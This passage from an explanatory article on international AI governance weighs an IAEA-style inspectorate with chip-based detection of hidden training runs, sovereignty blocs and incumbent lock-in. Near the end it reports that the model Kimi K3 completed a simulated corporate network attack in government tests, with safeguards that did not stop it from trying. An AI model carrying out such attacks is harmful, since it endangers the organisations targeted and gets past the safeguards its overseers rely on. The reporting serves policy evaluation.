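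A separate treaty would give countries a reason to join by allowing only those with regulatory systems certified by the agency to import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield points out that one to three companies dominate many steps in the AI supply chain, while each controlled nuclear item has between six and 59 manufacturers.

Inspectors could find a hidden training run without seeing a company's code. In one method, they send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with undeclared work, but the inspectors learn only whether it is in use.

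This design is best suited to the risks of racing and loss of control, because each side could check that the other had stopped. But the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries would all have to agree, and the Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI. Belfield expects the process to take years or decades. In November 2026 the UN secretary-general asked countries to set up AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

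The nuclear example shows that states can accept inspections on a large scale. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 checks in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But the agency can inspect only where governments let it in. Inspectors have had no access to key Iranian sites since Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports.

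Governments can also bargain over the terms of inspection. A planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia leaves out the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). Inspectors could arrive with two hours' notice, but only at declared sites (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*). An AI inspectorate with the same limit could miss an undeclared data centre even if it examined every one on its list.

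Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). *The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful, arguing that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That may be true of a secret military project, but companies sell today's frontier models to ordinary businesses.

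Belfield's plan also assumes that better models will keep needing much more computing power. Inspectors might monitor the wrong sites if better algorithms reduced that need or if developers spread training across many locations.

### Would a bargain over sovereignty harden blocs?

An access agreement led by Washington would probably exclude China, as all three proposals at Evian did. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, argues that export controls and zero-sum thinking make countries less able and less willing to cooperate. It calls for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, which is also Chinese policy.

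A group of middle powers that tried to become independent could also create divisions. According to Stanford FSI, Washington might see an alternative technology stack as a security challenge and undermine it by offering deals to individual countries. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that sovereignty itself is a strategic mistake, because chipmakers and their suppliers make progress by working together across borders.

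These objections to exclusive access deals are serious, but they are weaker against sharing warnings. Members of an agreement could let any country send and receive incident reports while keeping access to the most powerful models for themselves. A hospital in a non-member country would then learn about a dangerous fault, and members would lose little by sharing the warning. They could still withhold details that would help an attacker.

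### Would safety rules lock in today's leaders?

Countries with little AI industry have good reasons to distrust rules written by those with a lot. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Competing Views of Sovereignty* (2026) describes how the "haves" in an industry tell others not to worry about sovereignty, while the "have nots" do worry, partly for security reasons. Safety rules could also protect the leaders. Under Belfield's chip treaty, a country that wanted to build its first frontier model would need approval under rules the current leaders had probably shaped. The nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons while the other members promised never to acquire any.

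This is a strong objection to chip controls and to a summit track that selects members partly by their AI capabilities. It matters much less for regional testing and incident reports, which don't stop anyone from building a model.

Kimi K3 shows why the objection is hard to settle. In the British and American tests, it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The gap was narrowing, and the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A rule that delayed such a model might prevent harm and also protect American companies from a competitor. Negotiators could reduce suspicion by applying the same published limits to the leaders' models first, and by giving countries without frontier developers a vote on those limits.
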